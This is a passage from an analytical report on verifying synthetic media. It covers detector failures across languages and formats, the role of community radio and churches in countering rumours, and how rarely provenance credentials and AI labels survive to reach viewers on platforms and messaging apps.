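The independent videos from Ghana have held up better as evidence. A future forger might generate one speech from six angles, but would also have to get the videos posted from the accounts of six people who were at the rally. Community networks therefore have reason to collect other people's recordings of an event quickly, before anyone disputes it.

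Ghanaian politicians also exploited the journalists' methods. Newsrooms had been stamping "FAKE NEWS" on forged graphics that carried their logos, and party supporters began to put the same stamp on genuine reports they disliked. GHOne responded by adding recordings of politicians' words to its graphics. The recordings make a quotation harder to deny, but only if people can be sure that the graphic came from GHOne.

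### Languages and formats that detectors don't know

The Force's other cases show a range of ways in which software can fail. anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, describes the first four in this table, and Wojciak and anlen the last:

| File | What the detectors did | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia: audio of a former prime minister apparently ordering an assassination | Some did not support Khmer, and noise and compression confused others | anlen gives no verdict |
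| Sudan: walkie-talkie messages apparently ordering attacks on civilians | Low confidence, because their training data had no walkie-talkie audio | Inconclusive |
| Mexico: photo of the president with the drug trafficker El Chapo | Public tools gave conflicting results | More advanced tools resolved it with high confidence |
| Ukraine: photo of a wounded soldier, supposedly giving a Nazi salute | Conflicting results | Analysts resolved it by tracing accounts and similar images |
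| Georgia: video used in court against protesters | Flagged it as AI | Experts found only blurring and a red circle that an editor had added |

The Georgian case was potentially the most harmful, because a court could have thrown out or distrusted genuine footage over a red circle. Newsrooms and activists often add such marks, and they also blur faces to protect people.

Both detection software and human experts struggle with some languages. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, the Force's experts warned that missing training data had made the detectors less accurate. Experts who didn't speak the language couldn't compensate by listening for odd phrasing, so they had to accept the detector's result. In a Bolivian case, a linguist and native Spanish speaker recognised speech rhythms and grammar that helped confirm that a recording of former president Evo Morales was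 authentic. A local volunteer might do the same for a dialect that no forensic laboratory knows.

Wojciak and anlen see audio detectors moving towards designs that work equally well in every language. But in December 2025, Shaikh (2025) reported in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that detection tools in India were still inconsistent across languages. The evidence for this problem is mainly experts' comments on individual files, which show that it exists but not how many more mistakes a detector makes in Khmer than in English.

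Detectors also have gaps with video. Many look for flaws in faces, so they are little use on footage of an explosion or a fire. The experts thought that compression combined with darker skin could mislead the tools on a video of a former president of Ghana. People also film screens with their phones. One clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran reached the Force as a recording of security footage playing on a monitor, and each copy had removed more of the detail that a detector needs.

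Dubawa told Agunwa and Cobbinah that some paid audio detectors are robust but that many newsrooms can't afford them. Those newsrooms are left with free tools, like the ones that failed on the Mexican photo.

### What people conclude without any tools

Most people who receive a suspicious recording use neither a detector nor a tipline. Experience with AI offers little protection. Shaastra's *Believe it or not* describes how Kundu, a doctoral researcher who had built a deepfake detector, spent a whole day wondering how a childhood friend had met the footballer Lionel Messi before realising that the photo was AI-generated.

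Asking people how well they can spot synthetic recordings isn't very informative. Wasi, Priti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 people in Bangladesh for *Seeing Isn't Believing*. About a fifth had little or no confidence in their ability to spot deepfakes, and about 70% said they cross-checked information with other sources. Nine in ten respondents were students, and the survey did not test whether their confidence was justified.

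*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines comments on two posts on X about Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to be planning attacks on civilians. Investigators at the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording of him was an AI fake, although it was genuine.

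Most commenters were right both times. Of 106 popular comments on the fake recording, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. Of 105 comments on Ardol's denial, 91% expressed distrust of him and 2% expressed belief.

Only 10% of the reasons people gave for distrusting the fake mentioned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter and his motives. In another 16%, people accepted the recording as real and objected to the caption, for example by defending the army's decision to occupy buildings. The study counts these people as distrustful, although the recording had deceived them. Many of the others might also have believed the same file if a Sudanese journalist they admired had posted it.

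Ardol's critics listened more closely. About 35% of their reasons were that AI could not have produced the recording, and they cited its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Native speakers are well placed to notice these details, and they were right about what AI could do in 2023, but their argument will stop being valid, as the forensic experts' arguments did.

The study covers popular comments on two posts, and people who comment on political posts tend to have made up their minds. Mohamed also warns that comments are an uncertain guide to what people believe. Still, a case from Sudan shows what can happen when nobody checks. In March 2024 a member of the public made an AI recording of the militia leader known as Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. It was openly declared to be AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic, and Sudan's national television broadcast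 it.

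## What do churches and radio stations add?

Radio stations and churches can carry a fact-check to people who will never write to a tipline, and phone-in programmes also reveal rumours early. However, few can examine a suspicious recording, and some have spread falsehoods themselves. There is little evidence on whether they change beliefs, and it comes mostly from Ebola outbreaks and doesn't concern synthetic media.

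Any network that answers rumours has to hear about them, check them, and get the answer to people who trust the messenger. Tiplines attempt all of this, but church and radio projects often do only part of it, or do the checking in a limited way:

| Network | Hears rumours | Checks them | Carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simli Radio, a community station in Ghana | Listeners phone in | Staff ask officials and chiefs | On air, in local languages |
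| Radio Télévision Mont Bleu, a station in Congo | Listeners phone in | Health specialists answer questions | On air, daily |
| Radio monitoring projects in Uganda | Software and analysts listen to broadcasts | No | No, other agencies do |
| Coletivo Bereia, a volunteer group in Brazil | Volunteers follow religious media | Yes | On its website |
| Congregação Cristã no Brasil, a church | Members ask their ministers | Local ministers decide | Local ministers |

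### Phoning the station

In 2020, people in Kumbungu, a district in northern Ghana, heard that COVID-19 had reached nearby villages. Some turned to Simli Radio, the area's only community station. Its journalists asked the Ghana Health Service and local authorities, learned that neither had recorded an outbreak there, and said so in news bulletins and discussion programmes.

Simli now does this routinely, according to Dubawa's 2026 report *From rumours to facts*. Listeners report claims by phone, often during live programmes. Staff consult chiefs, officials and civil society groups, and sometimes use Google's reverse image search. Presenters then explain in Dagbani and other local languages why a claim is false and how the station found out. A check can take hours or days.

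The report gives the station's reach as about 800 remote communities and more than 2,000 households. If the total is close to 2,000, that is fewer than three households per community, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. The only evidence that the method works is praise from a few listeners, one of whom said she no longer easily believes every message she receives.

The main argument for radio is its reach. Listeners don't need a smartphone, a data plan or the ability to read. The research organisation Good Governance Africa cites a 2024/2025 survey by the polling network Afrobarometer, in which nearly 51,000 people were interviewed in 38 African countries. Of these, 59% said they got news from the radio at least a few times a week, compared with 50% for social media and 38% for the internet. In Madagascar, only 13% used digital news media.

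A large audience does not guarantee that people accept the message. On 15 May 2026 Congo declared an Ebola outbreak that had spread unnoticed for weeks, and many people dismissed the news as a Western conspiracy. Vérité Johnson, a journalist at Radio Télévision Mont Bleu in Bunia, started a daily 45-minute programme on which health specialists answer callers' questions. AP's *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (2026) reported in early June that residents had attacked health centres at least three times to demand the bodies of dead patients. Later that month, DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026) cited the charity ActionAid's finding that one in three people at the epicentre did not believe Ebola was real.

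These figures show how much distrust a station may face. They don't show that the programme failed, because it was only weeks old and nobody appears to have compared its listeners with other people. One Bunia resident doubted real deaths partly because she distrusted pictures. She told AP that people only saw "images and montages on our phone", and a radio programme can't offer her better pictures.

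### Software that listens to phone-ins

Phone-in programmes also let outsiders hear what worries people who are rarely online. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a UN data team in Kampala used speech recognition to find rumours and questions on local stations. It passed the results to Uganda's health ministry and its partners, who preferred plain text reports to online dashboards. UN Global Pulse's *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation* credits the work with raising trust and so leading more Ugandans to get vaccinated. It also notes that precise measures of the impact are not available, so the effect on vaccination is unconfirmed.

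A team at Makerere University published more detail about a similar system. Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions*, describe recording six Ugandan stations from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. between October and December 2022, during an Ebola outbreak. The process had three stages:

1. Software transcribed the broadcasts in English and Luganda.
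2. It searched the transcripts for keywords, such as "vaccine" or the names of affected districts.
3. Analysts listened to the matching clips and noted who was speaking and what they said.

The software got 4.2% of words wrong in a test on only 20 minutes of English, and 47% wrong in Luganda radio speech. That second error rate would make a transcript almost useless, but the system only has to catch a few keywords for a person to listen to the clip. The study reports a perfect score for spotting its Luganda keywords in 7.5 hours of radio. That score seems slightly too high, because the study's own results show only five correct detections of a word that was used ten times.

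Of the Ebola conversations that the analysts classified, 80 came from ordinary listeners and 255 were government adverts. Some people believed that nobody had tested the vaccines on people in the places where the virus originated. A health ministry could prepare an answer to that, but the project only monitored the conversations and did not broadcast corrections. Its software worked from transcripts, as Cofacts' does, so it could not have flagged a deepfake.

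### Fact-checkers who supply the stations

A small station can leave most of the checking to another organisation. Fact-Check Ghana, a project of the Media Foundation for West Africa, sends its findings over WhatsApp to more than 100 radio and television stations that broadcast in over 45 languages. Stations also invite its fact-checkers onto programmes to explain their verdicts, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Ghana’s valiant fight against disinformation on digital battlefield*. The Press Council's *Francophone media normalise fact-checking with creativity* reports that in the Central African Republic, where few people have internet access, Centrafrique Check broadcasts its work on the radio in Sango, a national language.

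This seems the most promising arrangement for synthetic media, because the forensic work stays with people who can do it or can send the file to specialists. The station contributes a familiar voice and the local language. But the number of stations on a mailing list is a poor measure of how often they broadcast a fact-check, or of how many people who heard the rumour are listening when they do.

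Places of worship can also help people find a verification service. When Dubawa launched a WhatsApp audio service in December 2022, its volunteers went to markets and places of worship in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone to register members. People can send a claim by voice message and hear the answer in languages such as Twi and Krio, so they don't need to be able to read.

### Checking claims for believers

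Coletivo Bereia is the best-documented project that checks claims in religious circles, but it is not a church network. The sociologist Alexandre Brasil Fonseca and the communication researcher Magali do Nascimento Cunha proposed it in 2019. Its volunteers are mostly lecturers, researchers and students of communication. They are spread across Brazil and have no office. Rocha and Fort (2021), in *Jornalismo colaborativo especializado em religião*, counted 22 active members and 293 published checks in 21 months, or about 14 a month.

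Bereia's most-read check in August 2021 was already a year old. It examined a video in which a lawyer claimed that Brazil's Supreme Court wanted to "take God out" of democracy. Bereia identified three claims in the video and found them all false. For example, the lawyer suggested that the courts would remove only Christian candidates from office for abusing religious power. Bereia explained that the actual legal debate concerned candidates who use churches to ask for votes.

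A secular fact-checker could have established the same facts. Rocha and Fort argue that Bereia's advantage is its understanding of religious language and its readers' worldview. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether churchgoers read or believe the checks.

Forgers also target this audience. Comprova's *Áudio de Moraes sobre proibir linguajar evangélico foi feito por IA* debunked an AI-made recording in which a Supreme Court judge seemed to promise a ban on phrases that evangelicals use in worship. In the Philippines, a fake video showed Senator Rodante Marcoleta promising to push for online worship at the church Iglesia ni Cristo. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) traced the pictures to a television appearance in which he talked about campaign donations. In both cases, professional fact-checkers published the correction.

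### Asking the minister

Some believers take their doubts to a cleric instead, as a member of a Lutheran church in Charlotte, North Carolina, did with a YouTube sermon supposedly by the evangelist Billy Graham. The vicar, Pauling (2026), writes in *Beware of Billy Graham deepfakes* that the voice sounded right to him. The words showed that the sermon was fake, because "Graham" cited a Vatican document from 2016, years after he had stopped preaching, and asked viewers to leave comments.

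A cleric may notice such mistakes sooner than a forensic specialist would, though a more careful forger would not have made them. The video had gone viral, according to The Baptist Paper's *AI-generated deepfakes, Billy Graham and creating confusion — and opportunity?* (2026). Pauling published an article about it, but most of the video's viewers probably never saw the article.

A church can speak with more authority about its own leaders. OECD's *Vatican Warns of AI Deepfake Misusing Pope's Image* (2025) records a Vatican warning in May 2025 about a deepfake in which the pope seemed to praise the leader of Burkina Faso. The Vatican knows what the pope has said in public, but its denial would be less credible if the disputed recording came from a private meeting and embarrassed the Church.

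That conflict of interest is visible in Congregação Cristã no Brasil's *Desinformações em redes sociais* (2026), a circular to the church's members. It warns sensibly about deepfakes and channels that pretend to stream the church's services, and tells members who have doubts to ask their local ministers. But it also advises them not to watch or share material that attacks the church or its ministers, and suggests reporting false or abusive videos to YouTube. The circular promises to investigate complaints impartially. Even so, a member who received a genuine recording of a minister's misconduct might follow the advice and never play it, and one who did play it would have to take it to other ministers.

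### When the trusted voice is wrong

During Brazil's 2022 election campaign, the evangelical pastor André Valadão posted a video in which he said that the electoral court had sent a summons to his home, and then began to recite denials about Lula. Brasil de Fato called his story about the court a lie and reported that he spent hours on social media repeating claims that had already been disproved, such as that Lula would censor the press.

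Churches have also played synthetic media to their congregations. In September 2025, days after the killing of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the pastor Jack Graham played about a minute of Kirk's cloned voice at Prestonwood Baptist Church in Texas. Religion News Service (2025) reported that at least two other large churches, in Arizona and California, used the clip the same day. All three pastors told their congregations that AI had made it, and each congregation applauded. But a recording can easily lose its disclaimer when people pass it on, as the Hemedti recording did in Sudan.

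Other forgers impersonate preachers to exploit their authority. The Miami Herald reported that a follower named Sergio believed a deepfake of the Florida pastor Jennifer LeClaire. The fake LeClaire told him that "Satan is just trying to confuse you", which gave him a religious reason to ignore his doubts. The real LeClaire responded with a video that had more than 14,000 views.

Radio stations are exposed to fakes because their producers are in a hurry. Good Governance Africa says that community stations often receive clips from listeners over WhatsApp and sometimes broadcast them unverified during phone-ins. A faked clip of a politician's voice then needs to deceive only one producer to reach thousands of people. *Disseminating reliable health information*, a study of three community stations in rural Ghana, found that commercial media, herbal practitioners and religious leaders all played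 key roles in spreading false health claims. The researchers still favoured community radio as a remedy, because local doctors and health officers can help make the programmes.

The amount of false material on air is hard to measure. Dubawa's report on Simli cites more than 100 false publications that a coalition of fact-checkers recorded during Ghana's 2024 elections, 85.3% of which spread on social media and 1.5% on radio. The radio share is probably only a couple of items, and it may also reflect where the fact-checkers were looking, since a broadcast, unlike an online post, disappears unless somebody records it.

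Dubawa won funding to fill this gap with software that records and transcribes radio broadcasts in Nigeria and Ghana and picks out doubtful claims. In the version that Akinremi describes, human fact-checkers still verify the claims. The software could catch a station's own mistakes, which a phone-in is unlikely to do if the listeners trust the station.

Ownership can make things much worse. In 1994 the Rwandan station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines incited listeners to genocide and named people for killers to find. That case is extreme, but partisan control of broadcasters is common. Rocha and Fort cite 2017 research that found 11 evangelical denominations controlled 1,657 television licences in Brazil, though they note that a religious owner does not necessarily spread disinformation.

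### What the listener doesn't get

Someone who hears a recording on the radio has no file to forward to a tipline or run through a detector. A Content Credential can't help either, because the transmitter sends out only the sound. A watermark in the sound might survive the broadcast, but an ordinary radio has no decoder. The station often lacks the file too, because listeners phone in to describe a voice note without sending it. Stations that want to check recordings therefore need a WhatsApp number as well as a phone line.

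Correcting a fake on air is also awkward. If a presenter plays the clip to debunk it, people who tune in halfway through hear only the fake. A station can't keep a label on a sound the way a newspaper can print "fake" across a picture. It can describe the recording without playing it, or decide the rumour is too small to mention. PolitiFact noted that most news media did not report on an AI-made recording of Ghana's vice-president that circulated in December 2024.

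A radio station that has interviewed a district's chiefs and councillors for years could hold the genuine speech that forensic teams need for comparison, from people whom no national archive covers. Nobody seems to have studied this resource. Good Governance Africa recommends teaching radio journalists to compare suspicious clips with older recordings, trace sources and do simple audio forensics.

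### Does a trusted messenger change minds?

The clearest test would be to give a correction to randomly chosen stations or congregations and then compare their listeners' beliefs with those of other listeners. Researchers have done this with fact-checks sent over messaging apps, but none of the radio and church projects above appears to have done so. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the available methods, covers only misinformation that people mainly create and spread online, so broadcasts and sermons fall outside it.

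The best quantitative evidence comes from surveys during Sierra Leone's Ebola epidemic, and it is mixed. *Risk Communication and Ebola-Specific Knowledge and Behavior during 2014–2015 Outbreak, Sierra Leone* found that people who got information from more sources knew more about the disease and took more precautions. Electronic media, mostly radio, had the strongest association with both, but exposure to it was also associated with more misconceptions.

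There are several possible reasons. Stations may have aired rumours, or anxious people may have listened more and also picked up false ideas elsewhere. Listeners can also misunderstand accurate advice. Farm Radio International's *Radio helps listeners distinguish Ebola from COVID-19 in Uganda* (2026) describes a man who phoned a religious programme to ask why it was discussing masks, which he thought were only for COVID-19. His call gave the producer a chance to explain. Surveys of this kind can't separate these explanations or show that radio caused the extra knowledge.

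The evidence on community leaders is also about Ebola. *Importance of Community-Level Interventions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* recounts how officials in Liberia began with posters and radio messages saying "Ebola kills", which spread fear and distrust. People later found information from community leaders more credible than that from government health officials. In *Qualitative Review of Organizational Responses to Rumors*, people who had worked on the response in Liberia and Sierra Leone recommended combining radio with community meetings and drama, partly so that the public could ask questions. The papers report what people thought and what staff found useful, but neither measured how many false beliefs community leaders corrected.

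None of these studies tested whether a priest or a presenter can persuade people that a recording is synthetic, or that a disputed one is genuine. The Ebola results may not carry over, because a villager who hears that a hospital rumour is false only has to weigh one report against another, whereas someone who has heard a politician's voice has to accept that what they heard was fake. If the priest openly opposes the politician's party, they may also question his motives.

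## How many people do provenance signals reach?

A provenance signal reaches a viewer only if the camera or AI tool adds it to the file, editing and uploading leave it intact, the platform reads it and displays a label, and the viewer sees that label. Nobody appears to have measured how often all of these steps succeed together. Tests of individual steps suggest that most people who came across an AI-made picture or video on social media in 2026 saw no warning based on such a signal, and that these warnings were even rarer in private chats.

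### Which cameras and generators write a signal

Few cameras attach credentials to their photographs. In July 2026 IPTC listed professional models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, along with Google's Pixel phones. Canon's system is for news organisations. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds credentials to pictures edited with AI, so an unedited photograph from that phone would carry none. IPTC's list only gives examples, but it doesn't include iPhones or the cheaper Android brands, such as Xiaomi, Motorola and Tecno, that are common in India, Brazil and Nigeria.

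No public figure seems to exist for the share of phones in those three countries that can sign a photograph. It must be small, probably below 1%, because Google sells few phones in any of them.

Signed pictures are rare online too. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* is a running count of images with manifests among those its crawler fetches. At the start of July 2026, the count was 15 out of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from four in mid-May. A single publisher switching on signing could account for the whole increase.

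AI generators do better, at least those run by large companies. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed Content Credentials in their tools' output. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google's Veo also put a visible mark on their videos. According to the blog CalcSnippets, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images and previewing a public tool for checking them. Meta AI instead marks its pictures as AI-made in a plain metadata field that no signature protects.

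Companies that add provenance signals do not add them to every video. The Washington Post examined Sora in October 2025 for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* and found that the version for software developers added neither a visible mark nor a provenance credential, and that customers on the most expensive plan could download some videos without the visible mark.

Open-weight generators are a bigger gap. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer, so no company handles the output. The developer may supply code that adds a watermark, but users can delete that code, and there is no good estimate of how many forgers do.

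### What gets lost before anyone sees it

A provenance signal can be lost when someone saves a file. In a test for The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a Sora video kept its credential when the tester used the download button but lost it when he right-clicked and chose "Save as". *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported finding C2PA data only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI said that every Sora video had this data. Each was one person's test, and OpenAI may have changed its software since. But a user with no wish to hide anything could easily have ended up with a file without provenance data.

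Publishers can also lose credentials by accident. A news website usually makes several copies of each picture for different screen sizes and sends them through a delivery network that may discard metadata to save space. IPTC advises publishers to change the settings that discard metadata and to sign every copy.

Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, confirmed that its credential identified OpenAI and the use of AI, and posted the clip to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube added a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which it put in the expanded description, where viewers see it only if they click. The test used one clip, which is a small sample.

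A platform that removes a credential may still use it first, by reading the manifest during the upload and adding its own label. People on that platform would see the label, but a fact-checker who downloaded the clip or someone who received it on WhatsApp would have no manifest to check. Some platforms also read the data but show viewers nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and is one of C2PA's main promoters, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only internally.

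A watermark is more likely to survive this treatment, but it may help investigators more than viewers. In July 2026 a fake photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) write in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that detection tools eventually identified the fake through an invisible watermark. By then, many people had seen the picture without a warning.

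### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator has run the most useful tests of the platforms. In the first, in autumn 2025, its staff published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

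For its second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. All except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. IPTC then explained much of the difference between the platforms by looking at which kinds of metadata each one seemed to read:

| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognised |
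|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's plain field, but not Google's more complex credentials |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's field |
| TikTok | About a third | C2PA data in some files, but not Meta's field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's images, apparently no C2PA data |

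LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score by different methods. Each recognised two of the three companies' marks, and a platform that combined their methods would have labelled nearly everything in the test. IPTC recommends that every generator write both the plain field and the signed record. That looks like an easy improvement, because the marks already exist and the platforms are not reading them all.

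However, Indicator's staff used well-known tools and did not try to hide anything, so their test could not show how the platforms treat fakes that were never marked or whose makers had removed the mark. Even for these uploads, the result depended partly on which device the staff used to post the file.

Parsons told Indicator in 2025 that he expected platforms to display more credentials in the coming months, and the second audit partly supports him. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA's website. But Meta already had a seat on that committee when Instagram got the worst score, so membership does not reliably indicate whether users will see credentials.

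Viewers can also ask a chatbot about a picture, but like a tipline, this helps only people who already have a doubt. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, removed the visible watermarks from five images made by Google's image generator and gave them to Google's Gemini, which identified all five as AI-made. ChatGPT missed 92% of the Sora videos in the tests that The Decoder reported, although OpenAI made both products.

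### Multiplying the links

A person who scrolls past a forger's deceptive AI image will notice a label only if several steps all succeed. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so the overall chance can be low even when each step is moderately likely to succeed.

| Link | On LinkedIn | On Instagram | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forger used a major company's tool | 60% | 60% | Assumed |
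| The mark survived saving and editing | 70% | 70% | Assumed |
| The platform read the mark and added a label | 67% | 14% | Measured in Indicator's second audit |
| The viewer noticed the label | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| All four | 14% | 3% | Calculated |

For LinkedIn, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.14, so about one viewer in seven would notice a warning, compared with one in 33 on Instagram. If LinkedIn labelled every marked image that reached it, that share would rise only to 21%, because most of the signal would still be lost at the other three links.

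Three of the four figures are guesses, and the real ones probably vary a lot with the forger's skill. Someone sharing a silly picture as a joke has no reason to remove the mark, but someone faking a candidate's withdrawal on the eve of an election does. The images that can do the most damage are therefore probably the least likely to reach people with the mark intact.

The share of phones that sign their photos limits how many genuine photos can reach people with a credential attached. If one phone in a hundred signs its photos, at most about 1% of phone photos can have one when they arrive, even if every later step works perfectly.

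### WhatsApp, LINE and Telegram

There seems to be no published test of what WhatsApp, LINE or Telegram do to Content Credentials, but the way these apps handle files gives a fairly clear idea. When someone sends a picture as a photo, the app sends a smaller copy. The copy has different bytes, so the hard binding would fail even if the manifest came with it. On WhatsApp and Telegram, people can also send a picture as a document, which leaves the bytes unchanged, so a manifest should arrive intact. The recipient would still have to save the file and open it in a separate checking tool, because the chat doesn't appear to display the manifest.

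The closest thing to a survey is *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata*, a 2026 developer's guide that covers ordinary photo metadata such as location but doesn't test C2PA. It describes three different behaviours for WhatsApp and reports that Telegram keeps metadata. The Telegram claim is doubtful as a general rule, since the app compresses pictures sent as photos.

Encryption limits what the companies could do about this. Fact Crescendo's *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp* explains that Meta dropped optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages in 2026 but kept WhatsApp's encryption. Meta's servers could therefore check Instagram messages for marks, but not WhatsApp messages. Telegram could also check its ordinary chats, which are not end-to-end encrypted.

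WhatsApp could display credentials without weakening its encryption if the app on the recipient's phone read the manifest and reported nothing to the company. The app would also have to keep the manifest when it compresses a picture, or sign the smaller copy itself.

### Brazil's labels are not credentials

Brazil requires a different kind of signal. Its electoral court lets campaigns use AI in their advertising if they disclose it, and prohibits deepfakes that could deceive voters. Training slides from the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, TRE-MT, describe this disclosure as a clear notice from the campaign. A person therefore chooses to add the notice, usually as a line of text on the picture or in the caption, and it doesn't depend on any record in the file.

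The fact-checking agency Lupa tracked how well this worked in the 2026 election through its VigIA project. Working with an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas, its researchers ran suspicious political posts through three detectors and then judged the results themselves. In the first 11 days of the campaign, they confirmed the use of AI in 282 of 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reported that 37 of these came from the official accounts of candidates and parties, with no notice that AI had been used.

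By 28 September the researchers had confirmed 920 AI-made items, of which 554 (60%) were deepfakes. Common types were fake news presenters and celebrities who seemed to endorse a candidate. Only 371 of the 920 items (about 40%) carried the notice (Bezerra, 2026, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*).

Campaigns seem to have complied more often than other people. Bezerra reports that official campaign accounts published 24.5% of the items (about 225) and that candidates and parties published 75 of the unlabelled ones. If those two categories cover the same accounts, campaigns labelled roughly two thirds of their AI material and everyone else about a third. This makes sense, since a candidate can lose their candidacy or seat over a violation, whereas the court may never find out who runs an anonymous account. Ordinary users, including anonymous ones, posted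 525 of the 554 deepfakes.

The unlabelled share changed little in later counts. The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) put the total at 1,423 posts on 24 October, the day before the run-off, with 54% unlabelled. A month after the vote, the total was 2,563, with 57% unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026), which also reported a sharp rise in deepfakes in the run-off.

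These percentages describe posts that Lupa found suspicious, not all the AI material in the campaign. They may overstate how often AI material was labelled, because a post with an AI notice is easy to confirm, while an unlabelled fake that fooled both the detectors and the researchers would not have been counted. However, about a quarter of the September items were humour or satire, which may not deceive anyone even without a label.

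A typed notice has an advantage over a signed record because it stays visible when someone compresses or screenshots the picture. But no signature protects it, so anyone can crop it off a fake or add one to a genuine recording that embarrasses their candidate, as party supporters in Ghana did with the "FAKE NEWS" stamp. VigIA's figures measure how often people followed a disclosure rule, not how many Brazilians received a signed credential.

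### What the labelling laws require

Voluntary adoption has been slow enough that several governments have stepped in. Indicator named California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam as places that had approved rules on AI labels. Their laws differ in whom they bind:

| Place and law | Start | Main duty | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | AI companies must disclose AI-generated output | No duty on messaging apps |
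| India, amended IT Rules | February 2026 | AI tools must label their output, and large platforms must ask uploaders to declare AI | Platform duty concerns what users publish, so probably not |
| Vietnam, AI law | March 2026 | AI providers must mark synthetic media, and those who use it must disclose deepfakes | No specific duty on messaging apps |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2026 | Generators must mark output in a machine-readable way, and professional users must disclose deepfakes | No duty on messaging apps |
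| California, AI Transparency Act | August 2026 for generators, January 2027 for platforms | Large generators must embed a hidden disclosure, and large platforms must show provenance data | Covers "mass messaging" platforms, but it is unclear whether this includes private chats |

South Korea, however, announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, and the European Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market. The EU's duty to disclose a deepfake also doesn't apply to people who make one for personal, non-professional reasons, and these could include many of the ordinary users in VigIA's count.

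The laws mostly apply where files are created, so more files should carry marks. A law that makes generators add them could, for instance, fix Meta's missing credentials. Only California and India clearly put duties on the platforms that pass files on, and California's had not begun by early December 2026. California's law will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets an established standard, where keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed such data, so they would have to change what they do.

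No country's law can do much about a forger abroad who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. None of the five laws clearly requires WhatsApp to show recipients any provenance information, unless California's courts or regulators decide that "mass messaging" includes a family group chat.

### People whose phones don't sign

Wider adoption could cause harm. WITNESS has warned for years that if audiences come to expect proof of origin, they will be less willing to believe people who can't supply it. A person may be unable to supply it because their phone is old or cheap, or because a record of who filmed an event, and where, could put them in danger. Many people who film police violence or attacks on civilians are in this position.

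The risk depends on how common credentials are. Suppose that half of the disputed videos of some kind are genuine, fakes never carry a camera credential, and a viewer knows nothing else about the videos.

- If 1% of genuine videos carry a credential, a video without one is still genuine 49.7% of the time (0.99 ÷ 1.99). Its absence means almost nothing.
- If 80% carry one, a video without one is genuine only 17% of the time (0.2 ÷ 1.2). Its absence is now strong evidence of a fake.

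The viewer's reasoning in the second case holds for videos in general, but not for one filmed by the villager with a cheap phone. Her phone could not have signed the video, so the missing credential isn't evidence either way. But viewers rarely know what phone she used, and the attacker she filmed has no reason to tell them. As C2PA becomes more successful in rich countries, this mistake does more harm to everyone whose phone doesn't support it.

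IPTC's hopes for missing records show that it would welcome this growing suspicion. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* argues that "we must label what's real" rather than what is AI-made, because forgers strip labels from fakes. That is a good argument about forgers, but labelling what's real puts the burden of proof on whoever recorded the genuine event. The article accepts that phone and camera makers, platforms, browsers and operating systems would all have to cooperate.

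C2PA responds that the standard is open and optional, is meant for a wide range of people, organisations and devices, and takes human rights into account. Its supporters also say that adoption takes time, as a Google spokesperson told the Washington Post in 2025. Parsons's forecast that platforms will display more credentials is a similar reply. Both statements were about platforms and don't address people whose phones can't write credentials. If platforms displayed more credentials, it would be easier to notice when one was missing.

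Cheaper phones could close the divide if their makers added signing. California's law will require makers of cameras and phones to offer a provenance option on devices first produced for sale there from 2028, and some manufacturers may then include it on the models they sell everywhere. The law would not apply to a company that sells its phones only in Africa or South Asia, and it would not change the phones that people there already own.

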